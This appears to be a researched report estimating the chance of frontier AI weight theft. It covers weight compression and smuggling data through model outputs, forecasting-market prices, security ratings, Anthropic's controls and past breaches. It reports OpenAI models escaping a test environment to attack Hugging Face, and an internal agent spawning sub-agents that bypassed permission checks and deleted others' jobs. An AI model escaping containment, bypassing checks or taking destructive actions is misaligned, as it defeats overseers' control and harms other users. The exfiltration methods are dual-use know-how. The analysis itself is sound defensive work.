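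Brown and colleagues argue that thieves can compress weights much further than developers normally do, because thieves don't need the compressed model to run quickly and can repair a damaged copy later with more training. They replaced each small group of weights with the closest entry in a shared list, stored only that entry's position in the list, and then repeated the process on the remaining errors.

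Researchers compressed an open model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, which they describe as 16-fold compression. After retraining on about 0.01% as much text as its original training used, the model scored 54.9% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 56.5% before compression. A model with random weights scored no better than chance after the same retraining, so most of the knowledge must have survived the compression.

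It's less clear that this would work on a frontier model. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits per weight, though the researchers retrained it on much less text. They suggest that 100-fold compression may be possible, largely because the compressed weights of a 70-billion-weight model stayed numerically close to the originals, but they did not fully test what that model could still do. Compression might also reduce performance more on long hacking or research tasks than on a multiple-choice test, because small errors can accumulate over many steps. And if the developer already stores its weights at 4 bits each, compressing them to 1 bit makes the file only four times smaller, and the transfer in the example still takes 25 days. Sixteenfold compression of a frontier model seems plausible, but 100-fold is speculative.

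The type of output a service sends its users can affect how long a theft takes even more than compression does. Brown and colleagues consider a model about the size of GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each. The attacker controls 200,000 accounts and hides stolen data in a tenth of the output they receive. If each account gets ten pages of text a day, their figures imply the transfer would take more than 16 years, or about six months with 32-fold compression. If each account also gets one image a day, it would take about four months, or four days with the same compression. A company that caps its traffic at what customers need therefore gets much less protection if it also sells images, voice or video.

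Defenders can also make it harder to hide data in the output. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose re-running the model's answers on a separate, trusted server. A language model chooses its words partly at random, but the server can reproduce most of those choices if it starts from the same random number. Words the model would have been very unlikely to choose may carry hidden data.

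On an open model with 30 billion weights, this check left less than 0.5% of the traffic available for smuggling. The researchers calculate that stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days, up from about one. If the thief could still compress the file 16-fold, that would fall to about 12 days.

Developers could also send out less text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that the most capable model answer only short questions from a weaker one, which would then write the full reply for the user. Text is easier to compress than weights, so a developer might be able to set a limit on outgoing data that hardly affects customers but makes theft impractically slow.

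None of this stops a thief who avoids the network. Brown and colleagues explicitly leave out insiders who copy the weights to a portable drive, and one hard drive can hold 10 terabytes. Rinberg and colleagues mention development systems and backups as other routes. A strict cap should therefore considerably lower a forecaster's estimate of theft by remote hackers. It should lower the estimate for insiders only if the company also controls physical access to the machines and the copies of the weights.

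### This year's models and theft by 2030

Several of these arguments apply more strongly to a theft in the coming year than to one by 2030. Open models and distillation are good substitutes now but may not stay that way, and models that speed up AI research will become more valuable as they improve. A state might also get only one good attempt at a company before the company tightens its security, so it would make sense to save that attempt for a better model. Banerjee raises this possibility but suspects that attackers get many chances because security is hard.

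Anthropic expects defence to get harder. Its reasons, as reported by ai.rud.is, are that developers keep adding data centres from providers whose security varies, and that AI improves attackers' abilities faster than defences mature. But developers can also use AI to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and limits on outgoing data could become much stricter.

Someone who thinks theft is unlikely in the near term can therefore have a high or a low estimate for 2030. Suppose the chance that a state steals weights from at least one leading developer is 5% in 2027. If it stays at 5% a year, the chance of at least one theft by the end of 2030 is 19%. If better defences reduce the annual chance to 4%, 3% and 2% in 2028, 2029 and 2030, the overall chance is 13%. If the annual chance rises to 10%, 20% and 30% over those years, the overall chance is 52%, and somebody who thinks theft unlikely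 in 2027 should agree with the majority in Dean's poll. A low market price for a theft in 2027 would be compatible with all three cases.

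## What the forecasting platforms say

Two websites host most of the public forecasts on weight theft. On Metaculus, forecasters enter probabilities and earn points for accuracy, and the site publishes a median weighted toward recent forecasts. On Manifold, users bet a play currency called mana (Ṁ), and the market price serves as the crowd's probability. Together the two sites have hosted at least eight relevant questions, but only three have a probability worth quoting.

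| Question | Platform | Deadline | Forecasters | Probability | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a leak or hack make the weights of Meta's OPT-175B public by 2023? | Metaculus | 1 January 2023 | 57 | 1% (resolved No) | Close of question |
| Will anyone steal or leak the weights of any frontier developer's AI system before 2030? | Metaculus | End of 2029 | 6 | None shown | December 2024 |
| Will any exfiltrated (copied-out) AI have needed more than a set amount of training computation, by a set year? | Metaculus | 2026 to 2040 | – | None shown | January 2025 |
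| When will the weights for Apple's on-device LLM be leaked? | Manifold | 2026 | 2 | None shown | 2025 |
| In which year will a leak or theft of a major US company's frontier weights occur? | Manifold | – | – | None shown | 2025 |
| Will anyone publicly attribute a theft of a frontier developer's weights to a Russian actor before 2030? | Manifold | End of 2029 | 3 | 50% (uninformative) | December 2025 |
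| Will a major AI lab announce before 2027 that a cyberattack compromised the weights of one of its models? | Manifold | End of 2026 | 36 | 41% | 9 May 2026 |
| Will there be confirmation before 2027 that the "swarm" behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face took any OpenAI weights? | Metaculus | End of 2026 | 14 | 7% | 9 September 2026 |

The question about theft or leak before 2030 is the broadest, and a well-supported answer to it would be the most useful number in the table. Its page shows 65% and 57%, but these look like starting values in the boxes where visitors enter their own guesses, so quoting them as forecasts would be a mistake. The 50% on the Russian question is hardly more informative, because Manifold markets commonly open at 50% and three traders are too few to show that anyone has thought hard about moving the price.

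The question about training compute is also hard to answer, because its threshold for 2026 is ambiguous. It sets a threshold for each year in arithmetic operations used for training, and the one for 2026 is "10e26". That means 10²⁷ in standard computer notation, but many people write it when they mean 10²⁶, so it is unclear whether a stolen model trained with an amount between the two would count.

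Expert panels have focused on other risks. The highlights of a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts and experienced forecasters, presented in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), cover catastrophes, cybercrime and government limits on model releases, but not weight theft. The closest question to weight theft in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was whether an AI-enabled cyberattack attributed to a state would seriously disrupt a G20 country's infrastructure before July 2026. The consensus was 15% in about February 2026, down from about 20% in mid-January.

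Forecasters have also estimated how soon others will catch up without theft. Sentinel, a forecasting team that monitors global risks, gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Fable by March 2027. It counted a score of 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, as a match. In April 2026 the team's average forecast for an open model as capable as Claude Mythos was 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. The central forecast supports the sceptics' view that a stolen model soon loses its lead, but the range includes a lead of two years.

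### Theft, detection and disclosure

Most of these questions do not ask for the probability of theft. The Manifold question with 36 traders resolves Yes only if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses a cyberattack and says it believes the attacker stole the weights of a proprietary model. Somebody has to steal the weights, the company has to find out, and then it has to tell the public, all before the deadline. The probability of a Yes is roughly:

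P(announced theft) = P(theft) × P(detection, given theft) × P(disclosure, given detection)

A forecaster might think there is a 60% chance of theft, a 50% chance that the company would detect it in time, and a 40% chance that it would then disclose it. That forecaster should give a 12% probability (60% × 50% × 40%) to a question that requires an announcement, even though they think theft is more likely than not.

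The 50% for detection is close to the 47% chance, from Dean's forecasting session, that the US government would discover a 2027 theft within a month. The 40% for disclosure is a guess. Some traders reason the same way. One automated account on Manifold described a "triple hurdle" of a successful attack, the loss of weights specifically, and a public announcement. It put the chance of Yes at about 25% when the price was near 54%.

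The same formula can test whether a price is plausible. In the example, a theft has a 20% chance of being announced (50% × 40%), so even if one theft were certain, the price should be only 20%. Two thefts, each with an independent 20% chance of being announced, would justify a price of 36%, and three would justify 49%. A price of 41% therefore requires two or three thefts from these four companies. That is a lot of successful thefts, even though the question counts any attack since the market opened about two and a half years earlier, not just those in 2026.

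Alternatively, the traders may think that companies detect and disclose most thefts. If exactly one theft were certain, detection and disclosure would each need a 64% probability to produce the 41% price. Those probabilities are hard to reconcile with the secrecy around state attacks that experts described to RAND, so it is more likely that the price was too high.

Detection is less likely if a state uses the stolen model only in secret. A legal requirement could make disclosure more likely, and in February 2026 traders on Manifold gave an 83% chance that the US would introduce reporting requirements for AI incidents by 2028. But a company could comply by reporting confidentially to a regulator, which would not resolve a question about public announcements.

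The Russian question also requires attribution. A government, the victim, a major security firm or a newspaper that has investigated thoroughly must explicitly name Russian actors, and "state-sponsored actors" is not enough. The developer must have more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the stolen model must have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a quarter of thefts were Russian and investigators publicly named the culprit in half of the disclosed cases, the 12% in the example would fall to 1.5%. A forecaster could therefore be very worried about Russian theft and still think 50% is far too high.

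Metaculus has a question about a single past event involving the "swarm", a group of OpenAI models. The AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #78* reported that these models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In this case, the models themselves may have stolen the weights. The blog post *…but have the weights left the server?* urged the public to demand that OpenAI show that no copy had got out, though it conceded that such an escape did not seem "all that likely".

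If investigators had a 50% chance of confirming such a copy before 2027, the 7% forecast would imply a 14% chance that one exists. If they had only a 20% chance, it would imply 35%. The 14% estimate seems closer to the truth, because OpenAI already knew about the incident and had a strong reason to search its records. Neither estimate is much help in judging the risk of theft by a foreign intelligence service, which would try to avoid detection.

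### Converting prices to annual rates

Comparing these prices with longer forecasts requires an annual rate. If *p* is the probability of at least one event in the next *t* years, and the annual chance *h* is constant, then (1 − *h*)ᵗ = 1 − *p*, which gives:

h = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/t)

There are 236 days, or 0.647 years, from 9 May 2026 to the end of the year, so Manifold's 41% converts to 1 − 0.59^(1/0.647), or about 56% a year. Another automated trader on the same page put the chance at 18%, or about 26% a year. This trader argued that the closest any of the four companies had come to a qualifying disclosure was in April, when outsiders used Mythos without permission, and that Anthropic had said the weights were not stolen. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, the outsiders found the model by guesswork, so this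 report counts the incident as unauthorised access, despite the word "leaked" in the headline.

Both annual rates are for announcements, which ought to be rarer than thefts. The poll at Dean's workshop was compatible with an annual rate of 11% to 35% for theft by a state, announced or not. The Manifold question also covers thefts by criminals and older thefts that come to light late, which could raise its rate somewhat. But 56% a year for announcements is far above the rate that the workshop's worried specialists implied for thefts themselves. Even 26% fits the poll only if thefts are frequent and companies announce most of them.

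Converting to annual rates also prevents a misreading of price changes. If the chance of an announcement stayed at 56% a year, the price should fall from 41% in May to about 6% by 5 December, because only 26 days would remain. Somebody who saw only the prices might think that traders had become much less worried, even though their view of the risk had not changed. At the automated trader's rate, the December price would be about 2%.

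No developer announced a qualifying theft between 9 May and 5 December. This is weak evidence about how often thefts are announced, let alone how often they happen. The chance of no announcement in that period was 62% at the higher rate and 84% at the lower one, so someone who considered the two rates equally likely in May should now give the lower one a probability of 57%.

The conversion is unsuitable for the "swarm" question because the models either copied their weights out in July or did not, and more time only gives investigators more chances to find out. It is also less reliable over long periods because the annual chance is unlikely to stay the same. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly, and $46 billion if it progresses slowly. If AI helps people who steal weights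 as much as it helps fraudsters, the annual chance of theft could be much higher in 2029 than in 2026, unless defences keep up.

### How much the prices are worth

The 41% is based on very little betting. Traders had exchanged only about Ṁ1,800 on the question by 9 May. When the trader whose estimate was 18% bet Ṁ78 on No, the price fell from 43.3% to 39.6%. By a rough calculation from that trade, which assumes Manifold's usual pricing formula and no opposing bets, about Ṁ800 would have lowered the price from 41% to 18%. Manifold gives every new user Ṁ1,000, so a single new user could have moved the price that far.

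In a busy market, traders quickly correct a mistaken price because they can profit from it. Here they would earn only a small amount of play money after months of waiting, so the price could stay far from what an informed person believes. Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* had attracted 248 traders and Ṁ62,000 in bets by June 2026, but these were spread over dozens of separate predictions.

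Struct's *Will OpenAI release a new frontier model on December 8*, a page that tracks bets on the cryptocurrency-based platform Polymarket, lists $1.85 million in trading on whether Anthropic would have the best AI model at the end of June 2026. There seems to be no comparable real-money market on weight theft.

The number of traders also overstates how many independent opinions went into the price. The accounts behind the 18% and 25% estimates are both automated, and three AI agents based on Claude introduced themselves in the comments of the larger market. The two automated traders read the resolution criteria more carefully than many people would, but they rely on the same public material as everyone else. The account that estimated 25% cited the AI 2027 security supplement, which it read as forecasting a successful Chinese theft in early 2027 and not in 2026. Dean did not assign a probability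 to that event. The supplement and this trader's estimate are therefore not fully independent evidence.

Betting with real money would probably produce a better price, but insiders and thieves could exploit the market. Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that four accounts made more than $13,000 in December 2025 by betting that OpenAI would soon release a new model. If people inside a company traded on a theft market, its price might jump in the last few days before the company disclosed a theft, but it would reveal little about thefts the company had not noticed. A thief could also bet on the theft and then publicise it.

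Only one question in the table has resolved, which is too few to judge how far to trust the platforms on this subject. It was about whether OPT-175B, a language model that Meta was sharing with selected researchers in 2022, would leak before a deadline. The median forecast on Metaculus was 1% and the mean was 3.4%, so a few of the 57 forecasters gave considerably higher probabilities than the rest. The model did not leak before the deadline. The crowd scored 72.6 on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100. A constant forecast of 1% would have scored about 98.6, so the crowd was probably less confident early on, or its forecasts covered only part of the period.

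A single question that resolves No barely distinguishes good forecasters from bad ones. Someone who forecast 1% gave No a 99% probability, and someone who forecast 10% gave it 90%, so No was only 1.1 times as likely under the first forecast. The result also depended on which model the question covered and when it closed. In March 2023, about two months after the question closed, somebody posted the weights of LLaMA, another Meta model, online. A question about any Meta language model with a deadline three months later would have resolved Yes, and a forecast of 1% might have looked careless.

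Secret thefts create a deeper problem for scoring. If a state copies a model in 2026 and nobody finds out, the question about announcements correctly resolves No, but a question about theft itself would probably resolve No as well. A forecaster who correctly gave that theft a high probability would score worse than one who thought the weights were safe. Over many questions, the scores would reward people for predicting what becomes public, even on questions about whether a theft happened. Longer deadlines would reduce this problem, since some old thefts eventually come out. The Russian question partly addresses it by counting earlier thefts that somebody attributes before 2030.

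## What security reviews say about the leading developers

A market price on an announced theft depends on both the chance that somebody steals a model and the chance that the public hears about it. Security reviews assess whether a capable state would succeed if it tried. Outside reviewers, former officials and Anthropic disagree about details, but none claims that a leading developer could reliably keep such a state out. Estimating the probability of theft from this evidence is much harder.

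### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. According to Faisal, two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale. Reuters could not independently verify the report. EconoTimes noted in *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) that the ratings apply to the companies and not to particular models. A company may therefore protect its newest model better than its rating suggests, or an old model less well.

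Whether a company is "at" or "just below" level 3 makes little difference to the risk of theft by a state, but it matters for theft by criminal gangs and insiders. The press accounts do not clearly distinguish the two ratings. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) puts the companies "below" level 3 in the summary and "at or below" it in the text. Faisal describes their protection as enough to stop cybercriminals, which is true only of a company that has fully reached level 3. Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, said that the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

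Rosen also said that to be better protected, the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information, all of which could slow their research. Rosen wants the government to help with classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. Anne Neuberger thinks the government should require the companies to do more. She used to lead intelligence operations at the NSA, so she has a good idea of what a top agency can do to a target like this.

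Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair complaint about their precision, but it doesn't show that the rating is too low, because reviewers without inside access miss some of a company's weaknesses as well as some of its defences. Early in 2026 a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities, according to ai.rud.is. That system is separate from most of the controls that guard the weights, but in this case inside access made Anthropic's security look worse.

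The objection also has little bearing on theft by states, because Anthropic's own reports lead to much the same conclusion as the reviews.

### What Anthropic says about its own defences

Anthropic sorts its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Despite the similar numbers, these are not RAND's levels. ASL-3, the stricter of the two that Anthropic uses, covers both theft of the weights and misuse by customers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February sets out which thieves the standard covers. Comparing its list with RAND's shows that ASL-3 is narrower than SL3 in one important respect:

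| Attacker | Anthropic's ASL-3 | RAND's SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies | Covered | Covered |
| Insiders with no access to systems that process the weights | Covered | Covered |
| Insiders who have such access or can request it | Not covered | Covered |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | Not covered | Not covered |
| State programmes that specifically target the company | Not covered | Not covered |

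Anthropic's definition of the "sophisticated" insiders in the third row includes ordinary engineers with the right permissions. RAND put insiders with real access in the same class as criminal gangs, so a company that exactly met ASL-3 could still fall short of SL3. Anthropic's own account of its defences is therefore compatible with a rating of "just below level 3", even if RAND's reviewers saw no internal information.

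The report lists ten security controls. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems and stops staff and software from writing weights to storage outside its control, which makes the weights harder to take. Stolen passwords are less useful because employees log in with physical keys on approved devices, privileged accounts have to log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations. Anthropic also allows only approved software on employees' machines, separates its networks from each other, and monitors all of them for unusual activity.

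The main control against insiders requires a second employee to approve any request for access to the weights. How well this works depends on how carefully people check. If one colleague in five approves requests without much thought, a spy has a 20% chance of approval with each request and a 49% chance of at least one approval in three requests, though a refusal might expose the spy. Anthropic grouped possible attacks into six categories, including attacks through suppliers and physical attacks. None covers bribing or threatening staff, which RAND treats as a separate category.

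Anthropic listed the same ten controls in its second risk report, published in August, but told the public less about them. In February it had redacted a remark about one control, the second approval, whereas in August it withheld its caveats on six of the ten without saying which. Keeping such details from attackers is sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the controls work as described. Anthropic also stated more plainly that no frontier developer, itself included, has good enough security to stop states or sophisticated insiders.

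The reasons it gave for expecting protection to get harder affect either the number of attempts or their chance of success. More data centres of uneven security and attackers with better AI make each attempt more likely to succeed, while stricter controls on customers make theft more attractive and so lead to more attempts. Suppose states make two attempts a year on a company, each with an independent 10% chance of success. The chance of at least one theft is then 19% a year. If they double their attempts and the success rate rises to 15%, that chance rises to 48%.

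There is some evidence that AI is already helping attackers. Rao reported in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026) that a participant in a bug-hunting programme used Anthropic's model to break into OpenAI's in September 2026. Such help also makes RAND's scale harder to use. RAND defined its attacker classes in 2024 by people and money, but ten professionals with a very capable model may now be able to do what previously took a much larger team. A company could therefore drop a level on the scale without changing its defences.

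### Gaps that the company found late

Anthropic's reports are valuable because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses, but it can only report the ones it knows about. In August it raised its February risk rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". Anthropic wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors use these platforms to rate the model's answers, and a few had also used one to get unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, though not to its weights.

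Another incident in the August report is closer to weight theft. An Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored, gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted many computing jobs belonging to other people. Anthropic believes this agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check. The company found out because the jobs were gone. Copying a file would have left no such sign, although the limits on outgoing data might still have stopped the copy from leaving. Anthropic has since added controls that would very probably have prevented the agents from skipping the checks.

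Such incidents also add AI agents to the list of possible thieves. An agent inside the company can have an employee's access and a professional hacker's skills, so it fits badly into attacker classes defined by team size and budget. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists weight security among the measures that block harmful actions by the company's own models.

Meanwhile the defences have improved. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April, after the security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and employees were using so many autonomous agents that existing access controls were no longer suitable. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product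 features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

As a result, fewer employees and automated accounts have permanent access to systems that hold weights, and Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic that hasn't been specifically allowed. These changes partly meet two of Rosen's three requests: isolation from outside networks and fewer people with access. Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes gives a date for the reviews, so the reviewers may have missed some of this work. However, the work was not enough to reach SL4. Most teams had finished it before the August report, in which Anthropic still did not claim to be able to stop states.

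### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's public commitments on weight security are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework from September 2023. At the start of May 2025, the policy's ASL-3 standard required strong protection against criminals, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, the company's own employees, and state hackers using broad methods not aimed specifically at Anthropic. The only insiders it explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a state. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and to any insider compromised by a state. About a week later, it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.

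The list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reasons for lowering its security standard. They do not include being unable to meet the old standard, although the timing makes it look that way. ASL-3 mainly addressed the danger that many people would get help with chemical or biological weapons from an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick for getting past the safeguards that anyone can copy, than through theft. The few employees who could steal the model therefore added little to the risk. A second danger, sabotage by AI systems inside the company, generally did not require theft.

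These are reasons to think a theft by an insider would do limited harm, not that it is unlikely. They are also weaker now than in 2025. A state that wanted Mythos would probably want it for hacking, and ai.rud.is points out that offensive hacking is not one of the four threats Anthropic's policy requires it to assess. An employee who gave the weights to an intelligence service could do a lot of damage even if few people ever used the unguarded model.

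The change also added to a dispute over whether staff at cloud companies could steal model weights. Anthropic offers its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run them in their own data centres. Critics argued that employees there could copy the weights from the companies' machines, so Anthropic was not meeting its promise to withstand corporate espionage. Google is a particular concern because it develops competing models.

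One reply was that people at a cloud company count as sophisticated insiders, whom the standard no longer covers. Oddly, this would mean that Anthropic makes no promise to prevent a rival's chief executive from downloading Claude. Others replied that people at a cloud company may have physical access to the machines but have no authorised access to the weights, so the standard does cover them and Anthropic's protection against them is adequate. They added that Anthropic would still consider a theft by someone outside the standard to be a security incident.

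The second reply seems more consistent with the policy, which treated data-centre operators as suppliers and third parties. The February 2026 definition doesn't settle the question, because "persistent access" to systems that process the weights could describe a data-centre technician. A forecaster has to count these people under either interpretation. If 50 employees of a cloud company could reach the weights, and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance per year of helping a thief, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 5%.

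In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Version 3 separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. Transformer describes the change as Anthropic weakening its safety commitments under competitive pressure.

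Anthropic now mentions SL4 only in its recommendations. It thinks developers would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI. For the weapons risks, Anthropic itself plans to maintain or improve on ASL-3. For automated research, it promises "moonshot" projects on protection against the best-resourced attackers, and central logs of all critical AI development that its models will check for security threats.

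Even the recommended SL4 may not be enough for models that can automate research. Anthropic wants developers of these models to show that stolen weights would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even in the hands of people backed by a leading state. SL4 is not meant to stop a leading state's top-priority operations, and such a model would be an obvious target for one. Anthropic also says that the requirements should depend on the strongest plausible attackers, which could justify a higher level.

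Anthropic promises to delay its own work if necessary in two situations. If it has a clear lead in developing highly capable models, it will require a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will match those measures. Neither situation applies in a close race against a competitor with weak security, which is probably the most likely case. Anthropic's policy therefore doesn't give forecasters a date for SL4.

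### The other leading developers

The ratings reported in December cover only OpenAI and Anthropic. The public evidence on other companies consists mostly of policies, which describe intentions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 11 published policies that deal with the security of model weights. Nine companies, including Meta and xAI, have policies that define capability thresholds, the levels of model ability at which a developer should add safeguards. These thresholds don't show how well Meta or xAI guards its weights today.

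Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's scale directly. According to AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, the framework recommends levels from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on what a model can do. It recommends SL4 once AI research hardly needs humans, and SL3 for systems slightly below that. AI Lab Watch doesn't find the plans credible because DeepMind gives no details, has no mechanism for holding itself to account, and repeatedly stresses that these are only recommendations. The lack of detail is a good reason not to count on the plans, but it doesn't show that DeepMind's security is poor, and Google may well have better security than companies that publish more.

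Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that OpenAI accepts in its framework that models it uses only internally may need more protection than those it offers to the public. Internal models deserve this attention because they may be a company's most capable. Attack Surface AI proposes that companies should be able to protect them against at least OC4 attackers. If the December ratings are right, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can do this.

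The lack of ratings for other companies matters a great deal when estimating the chance of theft from at least one leading developer. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic each face a 10% chance of theft in a given year, and that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each face 20%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 19% for the first two companies and 59% for all five. Most of the five-company risk comes from the three that the December reviews did not cover.

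### From a security level to a probability

A security level describes how likely a company is to defeat a certain kind of attacker, if that attacker tries. Dean's 95% chance of defeating an OC4 attempt applies only to a company at level 4. OpenAI and Anthropic are at level 3 at best, so the definition implies only that an OC4 attempt against them has more than a 5% chance of success. The ratings are consistent with a chance of 6% or 60%.

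The number of attempts matters just as much. The table gives the chance of at least one theft from a single company in a year, if the attempts are independent:

| OC4 attempts on the company | 5% success per attempt | 10% success per attempt | 25% success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every two years (a 50% chance each year) | 2.5% | 5% | 12.5% |
| One a year | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Three a year | 14% | 27% | 58% |
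| Six a year | 26% | 47% | 82% |

All of these figures except those in the first column are compatible with a level 3 rating, and they range from 5% to 82%. Outsiders could narrow the range for the success rate by hiring skilled hackers to attack the company with its permission. Only the states that make the attempts know how many there are, though the agencies that watch those states have partial knowledge. Rosen's proposal to share classified threat assessments would therefore help companies estimate the number of attempts, which is the part they are least able to work out themselves.

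Assuming that attempts succeed or fail independently can also greatly change the estimated chance of theft. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a company's defences are sound and each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and a 10% chance that they have a serious hidden flaw and each attempt succeeds 41% of the time. The average success rate is 5%, so a reviewer who could not tell which case applied would give the company the same rating as if every attempt had an independent 5% chance. But the chance of at least one theft in six attempts would be 15%, compared with 26% if the attempts were independent. Over four years, with 24 attempts, it would be 29%, compared with 71%.

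Attempts to steal weights from the same company tend to succeed or fail together, because sound security mostly stops them for the same reasons, while a flaw tends to let more than one succeed. This makes at least one theft less likely than if the attempts were independent, but makes a series of thefts more likely. Anthropic's security work in 2026 would reduce the risk much more by removing a flaw that every attacker could use than by making each attack slightly harder.

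Dean's definition is also limited because it covers only two months, while an OC4 operation on RAND's scale lasts a year. If each two-month stretch of that operation had an independent 5% chance of success, even a company at level 4 would face a 26% chance of theft from it. In practice, the attacker's chances might improve over the year, because it would keep any foothold it gained unless the company discovered and removed it. Dean's definition was meant for a scenario in which AI advances so quickly that two months matter a great deal. If progress were slower, a company could meet the definition and still be in serious danger from a patient attacker.

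### How the ratings compare with AI 2027

The ratings are close to Dean's projection of level 3 for December 2026. Anthropic began limiting outgoing traffic in 2025 and tightened the restrictions in 2026, much as the company in AI 2027 does. Readers who had already accepted Dean's projection have little reason to raise their estimate of the probability of theft because of the December news, but anyone who had assumed that the companies were at SL4 should raise theirs considerably.

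The next step in Dean's timeline seems less likely to happen on schedule. The company reaches level 4 by August 2027, but only after China has stolen a model and the US government has stepped in. Without such events, past progress is the best guide, and experts' estimates of it differ. Ladish thought in February 2024 that most AI companies were already between levels 2 and 3, which would mean they have gained less than one level in almost three years. Thiergart estimated that most developers were just finishing level 2 in 2025, which implies a gain of about one level in less than two years.

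OpenAI and Anthropic would reach SL4 in 2028 at Thiergart's pace, but would still be short of it at the start of 2030 at Ladish's. The slower pace seems more realistic without government help, because going from defending against criminal gangs to defending against state agencies is a bigger step than the one before it, and neither company has publicly committed to doing so by a particular date.

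## What the known insider cases and breaches show

Public incidents show what people have done to companies and how long it took anyone to notice, while a security rating describes what an attacker could do. By 5 December 2026, no developer or government had publicly acknowledged a theft of a leading developer's closed weights. Insiders and intruders had obtained chip designs, source code, internal discussions and the use of a restricted model. Complete weight files had leaked only where the developer had already shared them with selected outsiders.

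The table measures both delays from the first known act.

| Incident | Who acted | What they obtained | Weights | Time until discovery | Time until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | An employee, Linwei Ding | More than 1,000 files on chips and data-centre software | No | 19 months | 21 months |
| OpenAI's internal forum, early 2023 | An outside hacker | Details of how OpenAI designs its technology | No | Unknown, but by April 2023 | At least 15 months |
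| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Unknown | The full model | Yes (leak) | Immediate | Immediate |
| Mistral's "Miqu", 2024 | A customer's employee | A compressed copy of an older model | Yes (leak) | Days at most | Immediate, confirmed within days |
| xAI, 2025 | An employee, Xuechen Li (alleged) | Source code | None reported | 17 days | 5 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A small group, including a contractor's employee | Use of the model | No | Up to 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
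| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's own models | Access to Hugging Face's systems | None confirmed | Days | About 5 days, or 10 for the culprit's identity |
| OpenAI's private code, July 2026 | Security researchers at Hacktron AI | Access to the code | None reported | The researchers told OpenAI | 8 weeks |

### Employees who took files

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where the company trains and runs its AI models. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that he began copying confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued until May 2023. Less than a month after the alleged copying began, a young Chinese company offered him the post of chief technology officer. He later founded his own company in China and circulated a document among its members saying they only had to "replicate and upgrade"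 Google's computing platform.

The files described Google's AI chips, the machines built around them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one computer. Ding's job also gave him access to confidential information about the models that ran on those machines, but all seven categories of trade secret in the charges covered hardware and the software that manages it. So his case is much closer to a theft of training methods than of weights.

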